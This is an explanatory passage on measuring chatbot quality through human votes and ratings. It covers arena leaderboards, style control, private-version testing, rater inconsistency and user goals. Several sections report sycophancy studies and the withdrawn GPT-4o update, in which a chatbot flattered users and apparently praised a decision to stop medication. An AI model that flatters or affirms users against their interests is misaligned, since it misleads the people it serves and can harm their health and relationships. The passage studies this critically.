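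Even small associations can move models many ranks when the models' ratings are close. With all the features included, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten or more ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard uses a simpler adjustment. In July 2026, switching on style control there moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

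The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with seven capability benchmarks. For Epoch AI's general index, which had 38 models in common with the arena, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but every difference was within the margin of error. Epoch's index didn't include GPT-5.3 or that version of Mistral Medium, so the comparison doesn't cover the largest moves.

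The adjusted rankings did not prove to be better measures of capability. The test is also limited because a model can excel at mathematics and still write letters that are hard to read. But a correlation of about 0.7 suggests that French voters were responding to more than bold text.

#### When length is a flaw and when it is a merit

Style control only counts tokens, so it can't distinguish useful detail from excess length. A 200-word restaurant review is too long if the diner asked for 80 words, but a longer answer about a medicine may be better if the extra sentences explain which other drugs to avoid. Adjusting for length removes a bias if voters simply prefer longer answers, but it removes some of the better models' real advantage if those models write more complete answers.

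Several of the Compar:IA results suggest that both happen. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. This is consistent with very short answers leaving out things that people need. Code blocks were associated with more wins on coding requests and fewer on writing requests, so voters may like formatting when it is useful.

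Other results look more like a response to appearance. Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% in conversations where the user had written only one message, but by 3.1% after several messages. The association with vocabulary barely changed. People may rely less on visual cues once they have seen more of a model's work. However, users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

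None of these data come from an experiment on style. An arena could separate the explanations by randomly showing the same content with or without formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend such experiments and, until they are run, publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. I would put more weight on a model's lead if it appears in both rankings.

Developers who learn from votes may still change answer length. In the second round of their experiment, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days of training. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lengthened its chatbot's median answer from 61 to 508 tokens. The chatbot's gap to NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control. Answers of 61 tokens were probably too short for many requests, so the longer answers may well have been a real improvement. But across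 the ten chatbots, changes in human ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores.

Operators can adjust for other influences in the same way. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula.

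### Private tests and uneven sampling

The Bradley–Terry fit assumes that the votes give a fair sample of each model's results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million votes and 243 models and argued that Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, violated this assumption. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site, so both sides of the dispute that followed had an interest in the outcome.

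Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, in which companies could put several unreleased versions of a model on the site under false names, see the scores, and publish only the best. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

Picking the highest of several scores introduces a bias even if the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. If $\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_N$ are the measured ratings of $N$ equally good versions, then for $N \geq 2$

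$$E[\max(\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_N)] > E[\hat R_k]$$

The dispute is mainly about the size of this bias. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the real effect is around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's operators add that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. They argue that if one version really is better, helping the company find it is part of a benchmark's purpose.

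A rough calculation supports the operators on the size of the luck. Against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a rating after $n$ decisive votes is about

$$SE \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 random draws is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 50 identical versions would gain about 14 points. With only 1,000 votes each, the gain would be about 25 points. A boost of 100 points would need real differences between the versions.

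Even a small bias can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. The leaderboard's operators correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a reader who looked only at ranks would have seen a difference that didn't exist. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

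The version that arena voters like best is also not necessarily the best version. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copy with no arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, and the copy with 70% arena data won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly as arena data increased. The operators correctly objected that Arena-Hard uses a model judge and isn't the arena itself. The experiment shows that arena data can help a model with arena-style prompts, but not how many points the model would gain from real voters.

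Companies got very unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. The leaderboard's operators said they show the best models more often to improve the experience for users. More votes don't by themselves raise a rating, but they make it more precise and give the company more prompts to learn from. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month.

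Retiring models can also distort the ranking, because the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but left the site early would never get credit for it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though the site's public code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

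#### What Arena changed

Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until the model has received enough new votes after its release. In its policy, Arena now promises to publish a list of retired models. It also says it weights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores.

Companies can still test several versions on Arena and get the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score. On his weblog, Simon Willison criticized the operators' first response for skipping this point. I think he was right that the missing scores matter, because the public still can't see how many versions lost, even though new votes can remove the luck from the winner's rating.

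### Near-copies of the same model

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. In the standard counterexample, half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the city adds an otherwise identical blue bus, Luce's axiom predicts that a third will choose each option. But the blue bus would take passengers mainly from the red one, and half of the commuters would still drive.

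Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test the axiom directly. They can test whether odds multiply along a chain of pairs, as the axiom implies. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. Any ranking that gives each model a single rating depends on this rule.

There is good reason to expect it to fail for similar models. If two versions of one model write almost the same restaurant review, but one invents a tiramisu, the diner has nothing else to compare and will nearly always pick the truthful one. When the models come from different companies, the diner also weighs tone, length and choice of details, so fewer votes depend on the invented tiramisu.

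Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier $k$ to the formula:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = k\,\frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_A-R_B)$$

They set $k$ to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it at 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With $k = 1.37$, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, a gap of 105 points, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%, a gap of 73 points.

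A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, though less clearly. Ties were also more common between versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). So people often couldn't choose between versions of the same model, but when they could, they agreed more than the ratings predicted.

Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard. No model's score moved by more than 8 points, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The problem matters mainly to developers who want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. They can avoid it by asking voters to compare the two versions directly. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

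To test Luce's axiom itself, the researchers needed choices among three answers, and they mostly used models as judges. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mainly from that answer, as with the buses, and raised the odds of choosing the other answer over the copied one by about 10%. But when the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average effect was smaller and no longer clearly above zero. In a separate set of ratings by people, the effect was clear for only one pair of models. The evidence against the multiplication rule is therefore much stronger than the evidence against the full axiom.

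### Rising standards

A ranking that combines votes from different months also assumes that voters' standards for choosing between two answers stay the same. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that hadn't changed during that time, such as dated versions that a company promises not to update.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

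Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts hardly changed the result, so harder questions don't explain it. A change in who was voting doesn't explain it either, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher in their first recorded vote. The simplest explanation is that people got used to better AI. The data can't prove this, since they don't show what other AI systems the voters had used, and the log doesn't include the text of the prompts or answers.

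The choice between two answers was much more stable. In 2024, which supplied most of the data, the stronger model's share of decisive votes didn't change on average (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). It had fallen in the first months of the study, when there were few votes and models. On this evidence, rising standards do little to distort the ranking, though the data end in August 2024 and models have changed a lot since.

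The ranking also doesn't show whether the answers are any good. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated, a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, just like an ordinary tie. Two models that both write terrible restaurant reviews can therefore get the same ratings as two that both write excellent ones. Across the whole site, the average model of August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

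Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models on the site as a reference. Across 18 such models, they found that "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the rise seen in votes on other unchanged models left only 0.19 points. Without such a reference, a company that asks users to rate its chatbot out of five could see the average fall and conclude that the chatbot had got worse, when only users' expectations had changed.

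## When a preference rating is a poor guide to quality

Rising expectations can lower a chatbot's average rating even if its answers stay the same. Ratings can also mislead when a rater has no opinion and picks a number just to complete the form, or sincerely likes an answer that is bad for them. Adding more raters can average out random ratings, but it can't correct a preference for bad answers that most raters share.

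### Ratings with no preference behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when interviewers repeated a political question months later, many people's answers looked almost random. They had apparently answered the first time without having an opinion.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people who rate AI outputs often do the same. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce the kind of answer that raters preferred. The argument applies equally to ratings that evaluators use to compare finished models.

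The paper sorts responses into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In each case, the same person scored the same reply more than once.

| Type of response | Where the rating comes from | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view and answers because the task requires it. | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" gets 10, 50 and 100. | Exclude it or give it less weight. |
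| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out at that moment. | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model gets 87 and 54. | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution. |
| Measurement artifact | The procedure fails, for instance because the rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the reply. | A reply that just repeats the user's message gets 47 and 1. | Fix the procedure or screen the raters. |
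| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be firm. | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person gets 63 and 85. | Use it. |

Constructed preferences can still be useful. Someone could reasonably find the Kanye West reply balanced one day and evasive another. A rater who prefers answer A to answer B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a developer can defensibly use it.

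The form of the question can also change the result. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose option A over option B in a direct comparison but give B the higher score when they rate each one separately. Rankings based on direct comparisons can therefore disagree with rankings based on separate ratings, even if the same people judge the same outputs.

Raters may also interpret the same question differently. Suppose the restaurant owner asks a chatbot what to do about a bad review, and raters score the replies on how "helpful" they are. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and prefers a reply that explains the review site's rules. Another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and prefers a reply that reassures the owner. A third takes it to mean actionable and prefers a reply with a draft response to post. Each score reflects a genuine preference, but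 averaging them mixes measurements of three different things. The company needs to ask a clearer question, because it might otherwise take the disagreement as evidence that people want different chatbots.

### Testing raters for consistency

A single rating can't show whether there is a preference behind it. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore look for cases where someone rated the same thing twice, or rated two things that should get about the same score. If rater $a$ scores each item in a set $X$ on two occasions, their consistency is the share of items whose two scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ are within 15 points of each other:

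$$C_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_1(x)-r_2(x)| \le 15\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A rater who scores 20 replies twice and stays within 15 points on 16 of them has a consistency of 0.8.

PRISM compared 683 pairs of ratings, each pair given by the same person for nearly identical prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (19.9%). In an appendix check covering far more pairs, the figure was about 55%. But these counts include pairs in which the chatbot gave different replies, as it did in about half of the 136, and a rater may have good reason to score different replies differently.

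The stricter test kept only the 44 cases where the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that wasn't yet firm.

The 57% figure covers only the 44 cases in which the rater had already been inconsistent, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement, because they called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of any preference a person might plausibly have about the reply. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category, which the definition nearly guarantees.

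In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers tested whether wording changed the scores, using three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. The same person rated both requests in a pair 281 times, and the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those cases.

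The results depended heavily on the topic. Only 5% of raters gave scores that far apart to two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, compared with 24% for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety controls. One person scored the reactor requests 100 and 0. The average scores for those requests were 80 and 65, so one wording seemed more dangerous to many raters.

In four other pairs, one version was more harmful than the other. For example, one pair had two descriptions of cruelty to a cat, one more graphic. In 7.9% of these comparisons, the rater scored the milder version as more harmful by over 15 points. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which version was worse. With only seven pairs in total, a few questionable decisions could change the percentages a lot.

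### How much inconsistency matters

Random answers do less damage to a comparison than one might expect. Suppose a share $p$ of the ratings come from people with no view, who on average give both models the same score. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-p) \times \text{true gap}$$

If 30% of ratings are unrelated to quality, a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 7, but the better model still comes out ahead. Random variation in the average shrinks with more ratings. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average is 2.5 points with 100 ratings and 0.25 with 10,000.

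This defence fails if inconsistent raters also lean in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that in PluriHarms they do. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

$$I = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same rater's scores on random requests}}$$

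The half of the raters with lower inconsistency ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters per request and checking whether most of them scored the request's harm above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests and shifted average ratings by about 13 points.

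Both numbers probably overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points. The appendix lists 17 flipped requests for panels of only consistent raters and 11 for panels of only inconsistent ones. Together, these make up about 18.6% of a dataset of about 150 requests, so filtering out the inconsistent raters may have flipped only the first 17, or closer to 11%.

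The ratio can also make raters look inconsistent when they are only distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. Someone who scores an ordinary privacy question at 5 and a request for help with stalking at 95 has a high variance within the privacy theme, while someone who scores every privacy question at 90 looks very consistent. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from the measure itself, and the link doesn't show that the stricter raters are right.

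Even 11% is a lot of changed labels for a company that uses five raters to decide what its chatbot should refuse. Removing a few bad raters in advance wouldn't solve the problem. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation in inconsistency, and raters ranged continuously from more to less consistent, with no distinct group of bad ones. It is not yet known whether filtering out inconsistent raters leads to better models.

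### When people prefer the worse advice

A rater can pass every consistency test and still prefer an answer that works against their own interests. The best-studied example is sycophancy.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In each post they chose, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

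The researchers then registered their analysis plans and ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum, then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

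The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group scored on 7-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
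| Willingness to use the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, but across the three experiments, those who received them were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In messages to the other person, 50% of the sycophantic group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group. A developer who chose between the two chatbots by their quality ratings would pick the one that made people less willing to apologize, and collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

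The second experiment also showed that ratings depend on things outside the text. The researchers told some participants that a person had written a reply and told others that an AI had written the same reply. Participants rated the replies 0.64 points higher when told a person had written them. The label didn't measurably change how much sycophancy affected their judgement, so people who thought less of AI advice were no better protected from sycophancy.

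These experiments measured only what people said they would do, not whether they later apologized. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. Every comparison was between a chatbot that affirmed the user and one that disapproved, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from sycophancy making people less willing to apologize and how much from criticism making them more willing. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

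### A comparison with no advice

To measure how a sycophantic chatbot affects people's decisions, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,510 Americans that included such a group. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or how to estimate a tax bill. In most of these tasks, the decision affected how much real money someone received.

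Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either with no chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, then those who lean towards a high number and those who lean towards a low one should end up further apart. For each task, Conlon and Schwardmann compared this gap with the gap among people who had no chat:

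$$\Delta = (\bar y_{\text{high}} - \bar y_{\text{low}})_{\text{chat}} - (\bar y_{\text{high}} - \bar y_{\text{low}})_{\text{no chat}}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average decision of each group. The ordinary chatbot, though sycophantic, brought the two groups' choices closer together. It lowered the choices of people leaning high by 0.11 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning low by 0.10, so $\Delta$ was about −0.22. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the opposite. With the more sycophantic version, $\Delta$ was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

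A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because two people can have good reasons to give different amounts to a stranger. But in tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. The most likely explanation is that it gave people useful information along with the flattery, and they partly discounted the flattery.

The ratings in this experiment also favoured the better adviser. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, a choice that counted for a randomly selected 1% of participants. These differences are tiny, and the last one is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

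The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People may like agreement only up to a point. The subject probably matters too. Someone dividing money between investments wants to get it right, but someone who has hurt a friend may mainly want to hear that it wasn't their fault. Bad advice is more likely to get high ratings in the second situation.

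### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, one user shared a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was proud of them for deciding to stop their medication.

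OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. In the training it describes, several reward signals score a model's responses, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

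OpenAI says user feedback is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But this feedback can also favour agreeable responses. The company believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their feedback and usage with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

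OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, and that night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data helped train GPT‑4o to please users, and similar feedback then made the result look like an improvement to OpenAI. Once developers train a model on a kind of rating, that kind of rating is no longer an independent check on the model. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the incident, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If a user gives a thumbs up to a response that praises their decision to stop taking medication, the rating records how they felt at that moment, but whether the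 decision was good for them may become clear only weeks later.

However, the incident doesn't prove that thumbs data alone caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who went further than the company and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI's own remedies were more modest and included testing for sycophancy before each release and letting testers' concerns block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

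### Do people generally reward agreement?

Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only if the user is wrong or the agreement is otherwise unwarranted. A chatbot that agrees with a user that Canberra is the capital of Australia should get a high rating.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, which develops chatbots itself, made this distinction in three datasets of human choices between responses. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by its users, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. An AI model rated how strongly each response agreed with the user, from 0 to 6, and assessed whether the user's claim was valid. Its verdicts on whether a response was inappropriately agreeable matched people's about 92% and 93% of the time on two sets of test cases.

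The researchers then calculated how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
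| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. These findings are good evidence that people don't simply reward flattery, and they suggest that penalizing all agreement would make a chatbot worse.

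Still, when two responses in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time overall ($28.4/(28.4+19.8)$). The largest number in the table is for Chatbot Arena users who made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as insisting that they had treated a friend fairly when they hadn't. Their votes strongly favoured agreement, in a situation very close to the one Cheng and colleagues studied. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims, so the result also depends on who judges and what their instructions are.

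A small bias in the scores can grow during training. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scores from a model judge. They used 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because judges applying them tended to favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one version of the model with a rubric that rewarded it and another with a rubric that rewarded its opposite. The versions rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately more often than the others, by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps and 2.95 points after 1,000. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions, so the problem lies in particular rubrics. The researchers didn't train any model on the three human datasets, so it is still unknown how much sycophancy those human choices would produce.

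Raters may also see a less sycophantic chatbot than regular users do if they rate only new chats, where the chatbot has no memory of the user. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, so the effect in real use may differ.

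### When ratings are sound

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings reflect real preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. They give three conditions for trusting a rating: raters share an understanding of the question, they have stable views about it, and the procedure doesn't distort their answers. Studies of sycophancy suggest that what the rater likes must also be a good guide to what the evaluator wants to know.

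The diner's rating of how well a restaurant review matches their own writing style meets all four conditions. The owner's rating of a fake review may be just as sincere and consistent, but it fails the last condition if the evaluator wants to know how the review affects its readers.

To check whether raters are consistent, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items again, with at least 20 other items in between. Each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeated items for a reliable estimate of consistency. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also recommend a "cannot judge" option, and separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity instead of one about overall quality. For greetings and other routine replies, asking whether the reply is acceptable makes more sense than asking for a score out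 of 100.

Having raters score the same items again won't show whether they understand "helpful" differently from one another, so evaluators should also interview some of them about how they reached their scores. It also won't detect a consistent preference for flattery. To test for that, evaluators can write messages in which the user is clearly wrong and have people rate one reply that agrees and another that politely corrects the mistake. If the reply that agrees gets the higher rating, evaluators shouldn't use ratings to judge that kind of conversation.

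## Measuring quality against what the user wants

Two careful, honest raters can give the same restaurant review different scores because they want to use it for different purposes. An evaluator can therefore ask how good an output is for a particular user with a particular goal, rather than how good it is in general.

### Requests, goals and motives

The request is what the user types. The goal is the result the user wants from that conversation, and the motive is the longer-lasting need behind the goal. The three people who asked for a review of the Italian restaurant typed the same request, but they differ in everything else:

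| User | Goal | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Diner | Post a true account of last night's meal | Finish a task they find hard |
| Language learner | See how people write reviews in English | Learn the language |
| Owner | Post a review that passes for a customer's | Win customers by deceiving them |

A lonely person might send the same request mainly to have someone to talk to, and would be happier if the chatbot asked how the meal was.

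An output can do what the user asked without meeting their goal, as when the diner gets a fluent review with an invented tiramisu. It can also meet the goal but not the motive behind it. If the learner has to write a review for homework, a finished text gives them something to hand in, but copying it teaches them little.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems and makes related distinctions. A user may specify an end state and leave the method to the system, or specify a concrete operation, such as cutting a text to 80 words. The system may act on what the user wanted for only one turn or keep acting on it until the user changes it.

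### What people use chatbots for

People's goals vary a lot even on a single chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. It classified 49% of messages as "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% as "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something) and 11% as "expressing" (sharing views or feelings without wanting either). Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages, computer programming 4.2%, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%.

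According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. Creating, finding and analysing images and other media grew to 7.8% of messages. These figures cover only personal accounts, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that such data probably underrepresent business and technical uses.

*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's workplace chatbot, M365 Copilot Chat, during one week in February 2026. Among people in real estate and property management, 38% of prompts were requests to refine existing content, and almost none were for help with programming. Among software and IT workers, 17% were requests to refine content and 20% were for help with programming.

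People request the same kind of output for different purposes. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, sorted conversations by what Claude produced and whether the purpose was work, personal or coursework. Of the conversations that produced a plan or strategy, 44% were for work and 49% were personal. For translations, 42% were for work and 44% were personal. A single "translation quality" score would therefore mix business documents with private messages, whose readers may care about different mistakes.

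The mix also changes over time. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If a chatbot scored 70 on personal conversations and 90 on all others, its average would fall from 83 on weekdays to about 80 at weekends, even though the chatbot hadn't changed. In an earlier report, Anthropic (2026) also found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

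These studies describe requests well, goals less well and motives hardly at all. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly observe a user's intent. Their classifier infers this from the conversation, as a human reader would. A message it labels "tutoring" may come from a student who wants to understand algebra or from one who wants the answers before class.

### How much users' tastes differ

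Logs record what people ask for, but not which answer would suit each person best. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates this from 128,317 English-language votes on Arena. The votes cover 105 models and were cast from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025.

The researchers recorded thirteen features of each answer's style and tone, including its length and whether it had tables, emoji or links. A model judge scored each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. When a second judge rescored a sample, the two judges put an estimated 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high), but they often disagreed about the middle band.

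The choice model gives every answer a value $V$ for a particular user. Leaving out a few smaller terms, it is

$$V = \sum_k b_k x_k + \delta_m - a\,L(s)$$

$x_k$ is how much of feature $k$ the answer has, and $b_k$ is how much the user likes that feature. The term $\delta_m$ covers whatever else people like about model $m$. $L(s)$ is the loss from an accuracy score $s$ below 10, and $a$, which averages 1, is the weight the user puts on accuracy. $a$ and the $b_k$ also vary with the kind of request. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' values predicts the vote.

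Accuracy had the largest effect on people's choices, but its weight varied widely. The table applies the estimates to two answers that differ only in accuracy.

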